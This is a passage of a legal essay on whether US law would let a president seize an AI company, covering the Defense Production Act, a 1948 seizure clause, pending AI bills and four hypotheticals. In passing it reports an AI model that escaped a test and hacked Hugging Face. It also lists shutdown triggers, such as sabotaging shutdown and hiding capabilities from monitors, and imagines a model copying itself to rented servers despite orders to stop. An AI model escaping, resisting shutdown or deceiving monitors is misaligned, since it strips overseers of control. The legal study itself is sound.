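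The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the act. On 5 March it formally notified Anthropic that it considered the company and its products a risk to the military supply chain, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The law firm Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) described this unprecedented designation as an apparent step back from the threat. The two measures are also hard to reconcile, because a Title I order would have assumed that the military needed Claude so much that the government had to compel access, while the designation treated Claude as a danger.

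Because the Pentagon issued no order, no court had to rule on what the government can make an AI company do under Title I. Rozenshtein suspected that this uncertainty was useful to Hegseth, who only needed a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

The dispute also weakens premise 2, that no statute authorizes a seizure, less than the severity of the threat might suggest. If the government had won every disputed point, the Pentagon would have had use of Claude on its own terms, but Anthropic's owners would still have owned the company.

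### A clause that does allow possession

The draft law provides the power to take possession that Title I lacks. Jackson and Clark both cited section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 against Truman, and it remains in force as section 3816 of title 50 of the US Code. It works in four steps:

1. *Order.* The president decides that national security calls for prompt delivery of articles or materials that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or for the atomic energy program. An agency orders them from a company that can produce them and tells the company which law the order relies on.
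2. *Refusal or failure.* The company must give the order whatever priority the president sets and fill it on time. It defaults if it does not, or if it delivers the wrong goods or too few of them.
3. *Possession.* The president may then take immediate possession of any plant, mine or other facility of that company and have an agency operate it to produce what the government needs.
4. *Payment.* The government pays fair and just compensation for any goods delivered, and pays rent for the plant.

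The president does not need a court order for any of these steps, and the third gives him the power Truman wanted in 1952. So premise 2 is false if it means that no statute ever lets a president take over a company's facilities. If an AI company refused a valid Pentagon order and the president took its facilities, he would be acting in Jackson's first category. A similar clause in the US Code's title on the armed forces applies only in war or when war is imminent.

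An AI company would have several good arguments that the clause does not fit it. The clause covers "articles or materials" but does not mention services or technical information, both of which the Defense Production Act includes. AI companies mostly sell access to a model that runs on computers they control, which is a service. The Pentagon could order a copy of the weights on a set of drives and call that an article, but a judge might not accept that the legislators of 1948 had covered it. The clause also requires that the purchase be exclusively for the armed forces, which would be easier to satisfy with a special military model than with the one everybody uses.

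The clause also might not cover the computers, because it lets the president take only the facilities of the company that defaulted. If Anthropic refused an order, the president could take Anthropic's offices and equipment, but not a data center that belonged to Amazon unless Amazon had also defaulted on an order. And because the government may operate the plant only to produce what it needs, the clause does not support taking over a company to shut its model down.

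The company also has some control over whether the third step comes. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest with a formal order under the Defense Production Act and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. If a company did the same with an order under the draft law, the president would have no refusal to act on. This defense is incomplete because the clause also applies when a company fails to deliver. A president could order a model that meets a very demanding specification by a very early date, expecting the company to fail. The company would then have to persuade a judge that the order was a pretext, which might be difficult when the order concerns military supply.

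If the president takes over a company without first placing an order, the same clause counts against him. Congress has set out how to get military goods from an unwilling supplier, and under Jackson's statutory coverage reasoning, a president who sends officials to run the company instead is ignoring that procedure. If Hegseth had taken over Anthropic's offices in February 2026 rather than threatening to use the Defense Production Act, Anthropic's lawyers could have quoted Clark almost word for word, since Truman had also left this clause unused.

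This clause is better evidence than the 1953 lapse that Congress has refused the power. It is in force, it deals with taking possession of a business, and the objection from *Chadha* does not apply to it because it is an enacted law. Vinson's objection still applies, though, because the clause does not forbid a president to take a plant in other circumstances.

The strength of the evidence also depends on why the president acts. If he wants a model for the armed forces, the clause applies about as well as it did to the steel for tanks and planes. If he wants to keep a dangerous model from thieves, it applies much less well, and the result would probably depend on whether the court followed Clark's narrow test or Jackson's broader one.

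Neither Title I nor the draft law mentions company shares, though taking shares might be the easiest way to control an AI company. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, writes that two special classes of shares will control Anthropic once it sells stock to the public. A trust will hold one class and appoint a majority of the board, and a company for the founders will hold the other, with 50.1% of the votes. Neither class has a claim on the company's economic value, so Porcaro suggests that the government might take both for far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic hoped for. He adds that shareholders could argue the president needs approval from Congress. That argument would be strong under these two laws, because a share is not a material, service, plant or other facility.

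### The bill to rewrite the act

Congress has recently had a chance to address these powers. On 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's threat, Representative Warren Davidson and four colleagues from both parties introduced H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0. The vote took place on 4 March, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026), and the committee sent its report to the House on 15 April. By mid-August, no senator had introduced a matching bill.

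The bill would put new conditions on Title I. As the Congressional Research Service reads it, a president could use the title's powers only to deal with a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster declared under federal disaster law, or a public health emergency. The service says this could narrow the president's discretion.

The change may be smaller than it sounds. A president can declare a national emergency on his own, as Trump did over the border wall and the tariffs. The drafters also put the new conditions in the subsection on the civilian market, right after the two findings about scarcity. Read literally, the conditions would limit a president who rationed chips among civilian buyers but not one who ordered Anthropic to serve the Pentagon first. For that order, the bill only deletes the words "or appropriate", so the president would have to consider the order necessary.

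Some of the bill's other changes would favor the government. The maximum fine for disobeying an order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. Agencies could also waive regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. This might let them set aside the rule that a company can reject an order for something it does not supply, though the Commerce Department can already override that rule.

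The bill would not give presidents the power to requisition property or take possession of a company. Its closest provision to government control limits the government's purchases of company shares. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its stock under the act and become its largest shareholder. The bill would allow such purchases only if the government's total holding stayed below 15% of the company's equity and the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms. The government would also have to try to sell its shares as soon as commercially feasible.

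If Congress enacted that limit, an opponent of an AI seizure could reasonably cite it as a sign that Congress does not want the act to give the government control of companies. But the limit would apply only to purchases from willing sellers. There is also no sign that anyone proposed a requisition power, so the committee's omission of one is very weak evidence that Congress rejected it.

One committee member tried to use the bill to respond to the Anthropic dispute. On 2 March, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, announced an amendment for that week's committee meeting. According to his office's *Silicon Valley Legislator Previews Congressional Action in Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute* (2026), the amendment would bar agencies from retaliating against developers of high-risk technologies who limit how customers use them in order to reduce risks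 to US citizens. Liccardo objected to punishing such companies with supply-chain designations or mandates under the Defense Production Act.

The amendment apparently was not added to the bill. The reported version's changes to Title I include no such ban, and the Congressional Research Service lists none among the bill's main provisions. Whether Liccardo withdrew the amendment or the committee voted it down matters little to the question of refusal, because a committee cannot speak for either house. His proposal would also have restricted the government's powers, so its failure cannot show that Congress refused to grant one. A government lawyer might cite that failure as a sign that Congress was content to leave Title I as it was, though the Court's warning in *Solid Waste Agency* about reading motives into failed bills applies here too.

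### The deadline of 11 December 2026

Title I is temporary, and Congress let it lapse in October and November 2025. It was next due to expire on 30 September 2026. H.R. 7688 would have extended it to 2031, but Congress instead extended the existing act for ten weeks in a stopgap funding law. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), the Senate passed the stopgap bill 90 to 6 on 8 August, the House passed it 370 to 48 on 1 September, and it became law the next day.

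Section 2004 of that law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), only changes the act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. It appears in a list of similar extensions, between one for overseas food aid and one for fees on chemical companies. Large majorities in both houses voted to keep the president's Title I powers, but their vote is little evidence that they had considered what those powers mean for AI companies.

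The act was therefore still in force in early December, with only days left. Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* on 7 December that negotiators had ended the weekend without an agreement to fund the government past the deadline.

A lapse on 11 December would be poor evidence that Congress wanted to take the act's powers away from presidents, because in July 2025 it set aside $1 billion for purchases under the act, available until September 2027. The administration was still spending that money in the fall of 2026, including $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

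But during a lapse, a president could not lawfully issue new priority orders or allocations under Title I, so he would lose his broadest statutory argument for controlling an AI company. He could still use the seizure clause in the military draft law, which has no end date, if its conditions were met.

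## AI bills that regulate companies without seizing them

Besides the lapse of 1953, the refusal argument relies on the AI bills that Congress has considered since 2025. By September 2026, members of both houses had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, as Bullis reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Some would give officials severe powers over AI companies, such as switching off a company's best product. An opponent of a seizure would like to argue that Congress looked at the whole range of controls and stopped short of seizure, but whether it did depends on what the bills contain and whether anyone voted on them.

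### A power to shut a system down

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) comes closest to the kind of emergency power Truman wanted. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident.

Reps. Lieu and Moran had two recent events in mind when they introduced their kill switch bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). An OpenAI model had escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, and in June the Commerce Department had needed to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models.

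The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Homeland Security would update both definitions every year.

The secretary of homeland security would first consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. He could then issue an order only if he determined that one of these things had happened outside a structured test:

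- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

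These triggers are narrower than the sponsors' announcement suggests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were already in use, but the sponsors objected to their hacking ability, and the bill does not count a dangerous ability as an incident. Theft of the weights by a foreign government would not count either, because the clause on unauthorized access to weights covers only a system that gains access to its own weights. The bill would therefore be of little use to a president who feared spies, even if Congress passed it.

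An order would work as follows:

1. The secretary orders the company to act in proportion to the incident. The company may have to suspend certain accounts, cut off all users, stop running the model or shut the system down.
2. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It preserves the model weights and operating records, notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has complied.
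3. The department verifies this, by inspecting the company's premises if it chooses, and sends Congress a report on the incident and the order.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If he does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington.

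The bill sets no time limit on an order. A Taft-Hartley injunction ends after 80 days, but a shutdown under this bill could last until the secretary lifted it or a court set it aside. After notice and a hearing, the department could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defied an order. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so few would risk defying an order while they waited for a court to rule.

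Even so, the company would keep the system. Its own staff would turn the model off, and its managers would decide what to do with everything else. Officials could inspect the premises, but they could not run the model or give the managers general directions, the kind of control Sawyer had over the steel mills in 1952. Because the bill says an order "may include" the listed actions, a government lawyer might argue that the secretary could also demand the weights. That argument is hard to reconcile with the company's duty to preserve the weights, which assumes that the company still has them.

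In late November the bill was still with the House Committee on Homeland Security. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

### Nationalization as an option to study

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, ten months before the Kill Switch Act. The bill, which includes the word "nationalization", would set up a Department of Energy program to test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a system, or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

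Companies would also have to give the department their code, training data and model weights on request. This would give the government the asset that was hardest to fit under the old requisition title. But the government could ask only for what the testing program needed, and companies would keep their own copies and stay in business.

The last of the program's eight tasks would be to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence roughly as AI that can work on its own for long stretches, match or exceed people at most tasks, and perhaps alter itself in ways that escape human control.

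A separate subsection of the bill gives the energy secretary 360 days to send Congress a plan for overseeing advanced AI, with yearly updates. The plan must include "clearly articulated options" for scenarios of imminent concern, but the word "nationalization" does not appear there. Officials would have to work on nationalization as an option, but could arguably leave it out of what they sent to Congress.

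The wording of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is modest evidence for premise 2, that no statute in force authorizes the seizure. If a statute already let a president nationalize an AI company, the senators would have had little reason to list nationalization among the options that officials should develop. But the wording is evidence only of what two senators thought, and an "option" could also be a plan for using an existing law, such as the seizure clause in the military draft law.

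The two senators' bill asks for advice about nationalization, so it is not evidence that Congress refused to allow it. The senators were apparently willing to consider nationalization in an extreme case. A court that took the bill as a sign of what Congress wants would have to conclude that Congress was undecided.

Enacting the bill would change this somewhat. Taft wanted Congress to decide about seizure when an emergency came, and a law that had officials prepare the option in advance would suit that approach. The bill's stated purposes are to give Congress the data it needs for oversight and to enable it to protect citizens, which suggests that Congress would make the final choice. But nothing in the text reserves that choice to Congress. The bill does reserve a much smaller decision to Congress. If the energy secretary proposed a new definition of an advanced AI system, it would take effect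 only after Congress approved it by joint resolution.

In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. If the bill passed, its program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and lawyers could then argue about another lapse.

### Half the stock by statute

Senator Bernie Sanders went further and asked Congress to transfer ownership of AI companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he promised the public a direct role in determining the technology's future. He presented the plan on the Senate floor on 1 June 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*, and introduced it as a bill, S. 4825, on 18 June.

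The U.S. Congress' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose what it calls an excise tax on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centers, AI chips or advanced robotics. They would pay in newly issued stock, enough to give the Treasury half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, so its shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. For every share it issued later, for example to pay its staff, it would owe the Treasury one more. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate the AI part within 90 days.

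The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the stock would be worth $7 trillion and could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. A seven-member commission would vote the shares on the public's behalf and elect as many directors as the shares allowed. The Treasury would receive half of each class of stock, including, at Anthropic, the special classes meant to control the company. With half the votes, it could block a decision but would need some private shareholders' support to pass one. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders wanted the public to be able to prevent harmful AI developments.

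The president would have little say over the commission. He would have to choose its members from lists drawn up by House and Senate leaders, get the Senate to confirm them, and pick no more than four from any one party. He could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The bill has no compensation clause, so it does not address the Takings Clause objection Somin raised before the text came out. He compares taking half of a company's stock to taking half of someone's house, and cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a building's owner give up a small piece of roof for a cable box. He also thinks calling the measure a tax makes no difference, because otherwise a government could take a house by demanding a tax payable in rights to use the land.

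Bearer-Friend and Polcz, two law professors whose idea Sanders adopted, disagree. Their paper *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* cites a 1929 decision in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed the beds of the Chesapeake. The Court treated the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and the professors argue that corporate stock is one too.

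The oyster case shows that a government can collect a tax in goods, but it offers much less support for a tax that takes half the votes in the taxpayer's business. Somin seems to have the better argument, because Sanders presents control as a main purpose of the plan. Still, courts usually give Congress a lot of room when it taxes, so the outcome isn't certain. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says only that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality if it becomes law.

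Whoever is right about the Takings Clause, Sanders tried to take property from AI companies by the route Black had in mind in 1952, asking Congress to pass a law. President Trump has preferred deals. In June he told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss government stakes in them. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) notes that his administration's earlier share purchases lacked clear government-wide authority in statute.

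The refusal argument lacks a congressional rejection of emergency seizure, and the likely failure of the Sanders bill would do little to supply one. Roll Call judged that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill would give permanent ownership to an independent commission, whereas Truman wanted temporary possession for himself. A senator could vote no because she thought the bill unconstitutional, thought half was too much, or preferred Trump's deals, and still be willing to let a president take over a company in a crisis. Taft held a somewhat similar combination of views about strikes.

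### Permits, a ban and a quarrel over state law

On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, also unveiled a much stricter bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

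This is the Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538). Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that the department's secretary would get complete access to the companies' digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. That access goes far beyond an ordinary inspection, but the right to enter a data center does not let an official operate it, and neither account describes a power to take possession.

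The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would set up federal oversight of the most advanced AI. Much of the debate over it concerns the states, which the bill as introduced would bar from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from exceeding federal standards, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws. The members disagree about which government should regulate AI companies, but neither position would take the companies from their owners.

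The table compares these bills with the Taft-Hartley Act. "None reported" means that the published accounts of a bill mention no such power or vote.

| Measure | Main powers | Seizure offered? | Vote | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taft-Hartley Act (1947) | Board of inquiry, 80-day injunction, report to Congress | Yes, in a House amendment | House defeated the amendment by more than three to one | In force |
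| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Compulsory testing; code and weights on request | No; officials would develop options including nationalization | None by June 2026 | In Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026 |
| Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825) | Half the stock, with votes and board seats, for a public fund | No; Congress would transfer the stock itself | None reported | Introduced June 2026 |
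| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Orders to slow or shut down a system | No | None reported | In House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal oversight; limits on state rules | None reported | None reported | Introduced; sponsor's outline of changes November 2026 |
| Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Ban, pause, permits, access to infrastructure | None reported | None reported | Introduced; sponsors still promoting it in November 2026 |

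S. 5616, a bill from the previous U.S. Congress, describes a September 2023 hearing at which a Senate subcommittee heard testimony that the government "may lack authorities" to respond adequately to extreme national security risks from the most advanced models. This testimony further supports premise 2. It also slightly weakens the explanation that Congress has not acted since then because no member knew of the problem, though members may still have been divided or busy with other things.

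### The AI bills and the tests of 1952

The AI bills resemble the 1947 record only in leaving out seizure. That record also includes a defeated seizure amendment and an enacted procedure, which the AI bills lack.

The AI bills in the table don't show that Congress rejected seizure powers, because none of them involved a proposal to let the president seize companies or a vote against one. The same is true of H.R. 7688, the proposed rewrite of the Defense Production Act. A defeated amendment, perhaps to one of the annual defense authorization bills, would help an opponent of a takeover more than additional bills that never mentioned seizure.

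Congress can make a reservation only by enacting a law. Even if it passed the Kill Switch Act, the comparison with Taft-Hartley would be imperfect. Under Taft-Hartley, an unsettled dispute goes back to Congress with a report. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary would report an order he had already issued, and the shutdown could continue whether or not Congress acted, so his report looks more like ordinary notice. The Risk Evaluation Act would make a better reservation because it mentions nationalization, but it looks less likely to pass.

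Even under Clark's narrow test, an enacted bill would matter most in the situations it covers. Suppose the Kill Switch Act were law and a company's model resisted an instruction to shut down. If the president sent officials to take over the company without issuing an order under the act, his position would be about as weak as Truman's, and the company would not need to show that anyone had ever proposed or opposed seizure. The act would help the company much less if he took it over to keep its weights from foreign spies, because theft is not one of the act's triggers.

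Somewhat oddly, a bill to give the executive branch more power would do more to prevent a seizure than all the bills that fail. In Marshall's decision about the *Flying Fish*, the president likewise lost because Congress had given him a limited power.

A government lawyer might cite *Dames & Moore* to argue that the act supports a takeover, because if Congress let an official switch off a company's main product for as long as he liked, it could hardly object to a short takeover for the same purpose. Vinson made a similar argument about the draft law in 1952 and lost. The argument would probably fail again, because the act allows an order only after a listed incident and gives the company a right to judicial review. A president who bypassed the act would avoid both limits.

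### Whether Congress has chosen regulation

Opponents of seizure can still argue from the bills as a group that members of Congress know strong measures are available and have settled on regulation as the way to deal with AI companies. The sponsors include Republicans, Democrats and a socialist, who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy. Yet when they want to control AI companies, they propose tests, reports, permits, fines and shutdown orders. The Ban Superintelligence Act would send some offenders to prison for 20 years, but the published accounts do not describe it as letting the president run a company. Even Sanders, who wants public ownership, would have Congress transfer the stock and would keep the president at arm's length.

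This is a fair description of what the sponsors have in common. It would also make it harder for a president to claim that Congress was indifferent to AI, and Jackson thought indifference might sometimes invite a president to act. But he also mentioned inertia, and dozens of bills without a law look much like inertia. Congress has not yet agreed to regulate the industry, so it cannot have chosen regulation over seizure. Cappelletti wrote in September that Congress had so far done little to rein in the industry, and that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on milder rules than Sanders's.

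Regulation and seizure are not always alternatives. A member might want testing and incident reports in normal times and also want the president to be able to take over a company if a model got out of control. In 1947, members argued about whether seizure or the injunction procedure was the better answer to the same problem. The AI bills do not show that anyone has compared regulation with seizure in that way, so they belong with the situations that Frankfurter said Congress had never addressed. They are near the bottom of the scale of signals, and any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will die.

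The new Congress could quickly produce a better record. The Kill Switch Act would be a natural place to start, since Democrats will control the House and Lieu will be among their leaders. A member could propose an amendment letting the president take over any company that could not shut down its own model. If the House debated and defeated the amendment, and Congress then enacted the bill without it, an AI company's lawyers could cite a refusal similar to the one the steel companies cited in 1952.

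## Applying the argument to four possible seizures

In 1947 Congress refused to let presidents seize plants to end strikes. In 1953 it let a wartime power to requisition supplies expire. Neither decision concerned AI, and the bills that do have not become law. A president who took over an AI company because its model had escaped could therefore argue that Congress has never decided anything about that kind of emergency. How much this objection helps him depends heavily on the facts of the seizure.

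### Whether a refusal about strikes covers AI

The objection relies on Frankfurter's distinction between problems that Congress has addressed and those it has not. A government lawyer would say that an escaped model is a problem Congress has not addressed.

The lawyer could find support in a 1914 brief by John W. Davis, quoted by Justia, that defended President Taft's withdrawal of public oil lands. Davis wrote that a president may have a grave duty to protect the nation in "situations not covered by the acts of Congress". In 1952 Davis, a former solicitor general (the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court), argued the steel companies' case, and Vinson quoted the brief at length against his clients' position. But Davis had also written that a president may not disregard the wishes of Congress once it has expressed them, so the brief leaves open how broadly to read what Congress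 expressed in 1947.

Congress's reasons for refusing seizure powers in 1947 favor the government, because they don't apply to a runaway model. Black thought members had feared that seizure would interfere with collective bargaining, which is not at issue here. Frankfurter added that Congress evidently assumed shutdowns in basic industries would come with plenty of warning, leaving it time to pass a law. Taft counted on the 80-day injunction to provide that time, but a model could escape overnight.

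In 1952 the government made a similar objection, arguing that the Korean War was a new event that Congress had not had in mind when it passed the Taft-Hartley Act. Justice Frankfurter of the U.S. Supreme Court answered that "the need for new legislation does not enact it". This is a good answer to a president who says only that times have changed. But the war had only made a steel strike more dangerous, and Congress had already legislated about strikes.

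A better reply for opponents of a seizure is that Congress refused to authorize the seizure of private industry as such, and that strikes only prompted the refusal. Frankfurter's survey of earlier seizure statutes gives this some support, because Congress limited the power every time, whatever the purpose. But the survey also shows that Congress often granted the power when it saw a need.

The reply seems weak for the 1947 vote, because the members' reasons were about labor relations. It is stronger for the property seizure statutes still in force, because their limits protect owners in ways that matter to any business. The seizure clause in the military draft law, for example, gives a supplier the chance to fill an order before it loses its plant. An AI company has as much interest in that chance as a steel company had. So an AI company's case depends mostly on how closely the president's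 action resembles something those statutes already address.

In the four hypothetical cases below, the president copies Truman's order by having a cabinet secretary take possession of the company and direct its managers.

### Hypothetical 1: a company refuses the Pentagon's terms

Suppose the country is at peace and the Pentagon wants to use an AI company's model without the limits in the company's standard contract. The company refuses, and the president orders the secretary of defense to take possession of it, although no agency has placed a compulsory order with the company.

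The arguments from rejection and reservation do little to help the company. The amendment that the House defeated in 1947 covered industries facing a cut in production, but this company is producing as usual. The Taft-Hartley Act reserved further measures to Congress only in strikes and lockouts.

The draft law covers this seizure, and the president acted without first placing the order that the law requires. That is probably enough by itself to put the seizure in Jackson's third category. Jackson and Clark both relied on the same clause against Truman, so this placement is fairly firm even under Clark's narrow test.

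The government would reply that the clause does not mention services, so Congress has not addressed AI services. Marshall's reasoning in *Little v. Barreme* is a good answer, because the *Flying Fish* also fell outside the statute and the president lost for that reason. If Congress requires an order and a default before the government may take a tank factory, it is hard to see why it would let a president take a software company with neither. A judge might still see software services as a separate subject that Congress never addressed.

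Jackson's view of military supply also helps the company. He read Congress's constitutional power to raise and support armies as giving it the primary responsibility for supplying them. He doubted that a president could seize a plant over "lawful disagreements" that arise when Congress relies on private business for those supplies. He was thinking of wage bargaining, but a dispute over contract terms fits his description just as well.

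Even Vinson's dissent would give the president limited help. Vinson stressed that the country's entire basic steel production was about to stop, and said the case did not require the Court to consider the seizure of "even a single industrial plant". If other AI companies are selling to the Pentagon on its terms, one company's refusal is not comparable to a national stoppage.

A valid prior order that the company had failed to fill would change the answer and put the seizure in the first category.

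### Hypothetical 2: a model escapes and no AI law exists

Suppose a model copies itself from its developer's computers to rented servers around the country and continues despite instructions to stop. Congress has enacted none of the pending AI bills. The company says it is handling the problem and refuses to let officials direct its engineers. The president seizes the company so the government can use its weights, records and staff to search for the copies.

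The company has to argue that existing statutes already cover the case, because it can't cite a seizure proposal that Congress rejected or a procedure that sends such emergencies back to Congress. The 1952 opinions differ on that argument. It would fail under Clark's test, because the Selective Service Act deals with military supply and the Taft-Hartley Act with strikes. The president's power would then depend on how grave the situation was.

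Jackson asked whether Congress had left the seizure of private property an open field. Congress still has laws on taking plants and on condemnation, so a judge who applied his phrase literally could choose the third category. But Congress wrote none of those laws to stop a dangerous product from spreading, and one of the three policies Jackson cited has lapsed. The second category seems the better fit, but only moderately. The pending bills do not change this, because bills that have not become law look like the inertia that Jackson put in the second category.

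The government would also cite Jackson's view of the commander in chief power. He would read that power generously when a president uses it against the outside world, but not when a president turns it inward, "not because of rebellion but because of a lawful economic struggle". An escaped model is neither a rebellion nor a lawful economic struggle. The government would compare it to a rebellion, since it defies lawful instructions and officials may need force to stop it. The company would answer that it is obeying the law even if the model is out of control. The comparison to rebellion supports cutting off the servers that run the copies reasonably well, but it is a much weaker justification for taking over the developer's whole business.

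A law would move this seizure into the third category, but a vote to refuse takeover powers might not be enough on its own. If the House had rejected a request for those powers after some earlier escape, the company could cite a rejection that concerned the right kind of emergency. But there would be no enacted statute for that vote to help interpret.

### Hypothetical 3: Congress has passed a shutdown law and defeated a seizure amendment

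Suppose Congress has enacted something like the AI Kill Switch Act, which lets officials order a company to shut a system down after a serious incident. During the House debate, a member proposed an amendment that would also have let the president take over the company. Opponents said this was too much power to grant in advance, and the House rejected the amendment. The same model then escapes, and the president seizes the company without issuing a shutdown order.

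This is very close to the record of 1952. The House rejected almost exactly what the president later did, and members explained why in the debate. Congress has also enacted a procedure for this kind of incident, which meets Clark's test as well as Jackson's. It is harder to show that Congress reserved the decision for itself unless the law also sends unresolved incidents back to Congress, as the Taft-Hartley Act does with strikes. The seizure belongs in Jackson's third category, perhaps more firmly than Truman's did, because Truman had at least tried one statutory procedure, the Wage Stabilization Board, before he took the mills.

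A president would have a more sympathetic case if he issued the shutdown order first, the company obeyed, and he seized it only because the escaped copies kept running. The government made a similar argument for Truman, who had waited for the board to finish. Burton replied that exhausting the available procedures did not "cloud the clarity" of Congress's decision to keep seizure for itself. By that reasoning, a president who has tried every legal procedure must still go back to Congress, which would be a hard result if the copies were doing damage every day. A judge who treats Jackson's categories as a spectrum, as Rehnquist did, might place this president a little nearer the middle.

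The argument depends only partly on why the House rejected the amendment. Suppose members had opposed it because they thought the president already had the power, as some did in 1941. The rejection would then count for little, but the president would still have ignored the shutdown procedure that was in force.

A different emergency, such as an imminent theft of the weights, would matter more. If the law did not cover theft, Clark's test would no longer help the company, and the defeated amendment would help only if it had also covered theft.

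### Hypothetical 4: an attack is imminent and the seizure ends by itself

Suppose intelligence agencies expect a foreign cyberattack on the power grid within days. One company has an unreleased model that could find and fix the weaknesses the attackers plan to use, but the company will not give the government access. The president takes control of the company under an order that bars renewal and ends after thirty days unless both houses of Congress approve it.

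Frankfurter and Burton expressly declined to decide cases like this, and neither wrote that the president would win one. Frankfurter left open short seizures that end automatically unless Congress approves them, and Burton left open seizures made when an attack is imminent.

Truman told Congress that it could reject his seizure, but the government would keep the mills if Congress did nothing, whereas the hypothetical order would return the company to its owners. This difference matters more since *Chadha*, because without a provision returning the company automatically, Congress would probably have to override a veto to end the seizure.

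The thirty-day order also avoids one of Jackson's complaints about Truman's order, that nobody knew "on what contingency it would end". Vinson compared Truman's seizure to a judge's stay, which keeps things as they are until someone with authority can decide, and that comparison fits the thirty-day order better.

To justify taking property in the face of an attack, the government would cite *United States v. Russell* (1872). During the Civil War, army quartermasters took three river steamers on the ground of "imperative military necessity". The Court upheld payment to the owner and said that an officer who takes property in such an emergency is not a trespasser if the emergency is fully proved. It mentioned "immediate and impending public danger" as well as war. Douglas thought that even a week's seizure of a plant needs the approval of Congress, but he put wartime seizures connected with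 military operations in a different category. Running a company goes much further than taking three boats, so the government would be closer to *Russell* if it took only a copy of the model and enough computers to run it.

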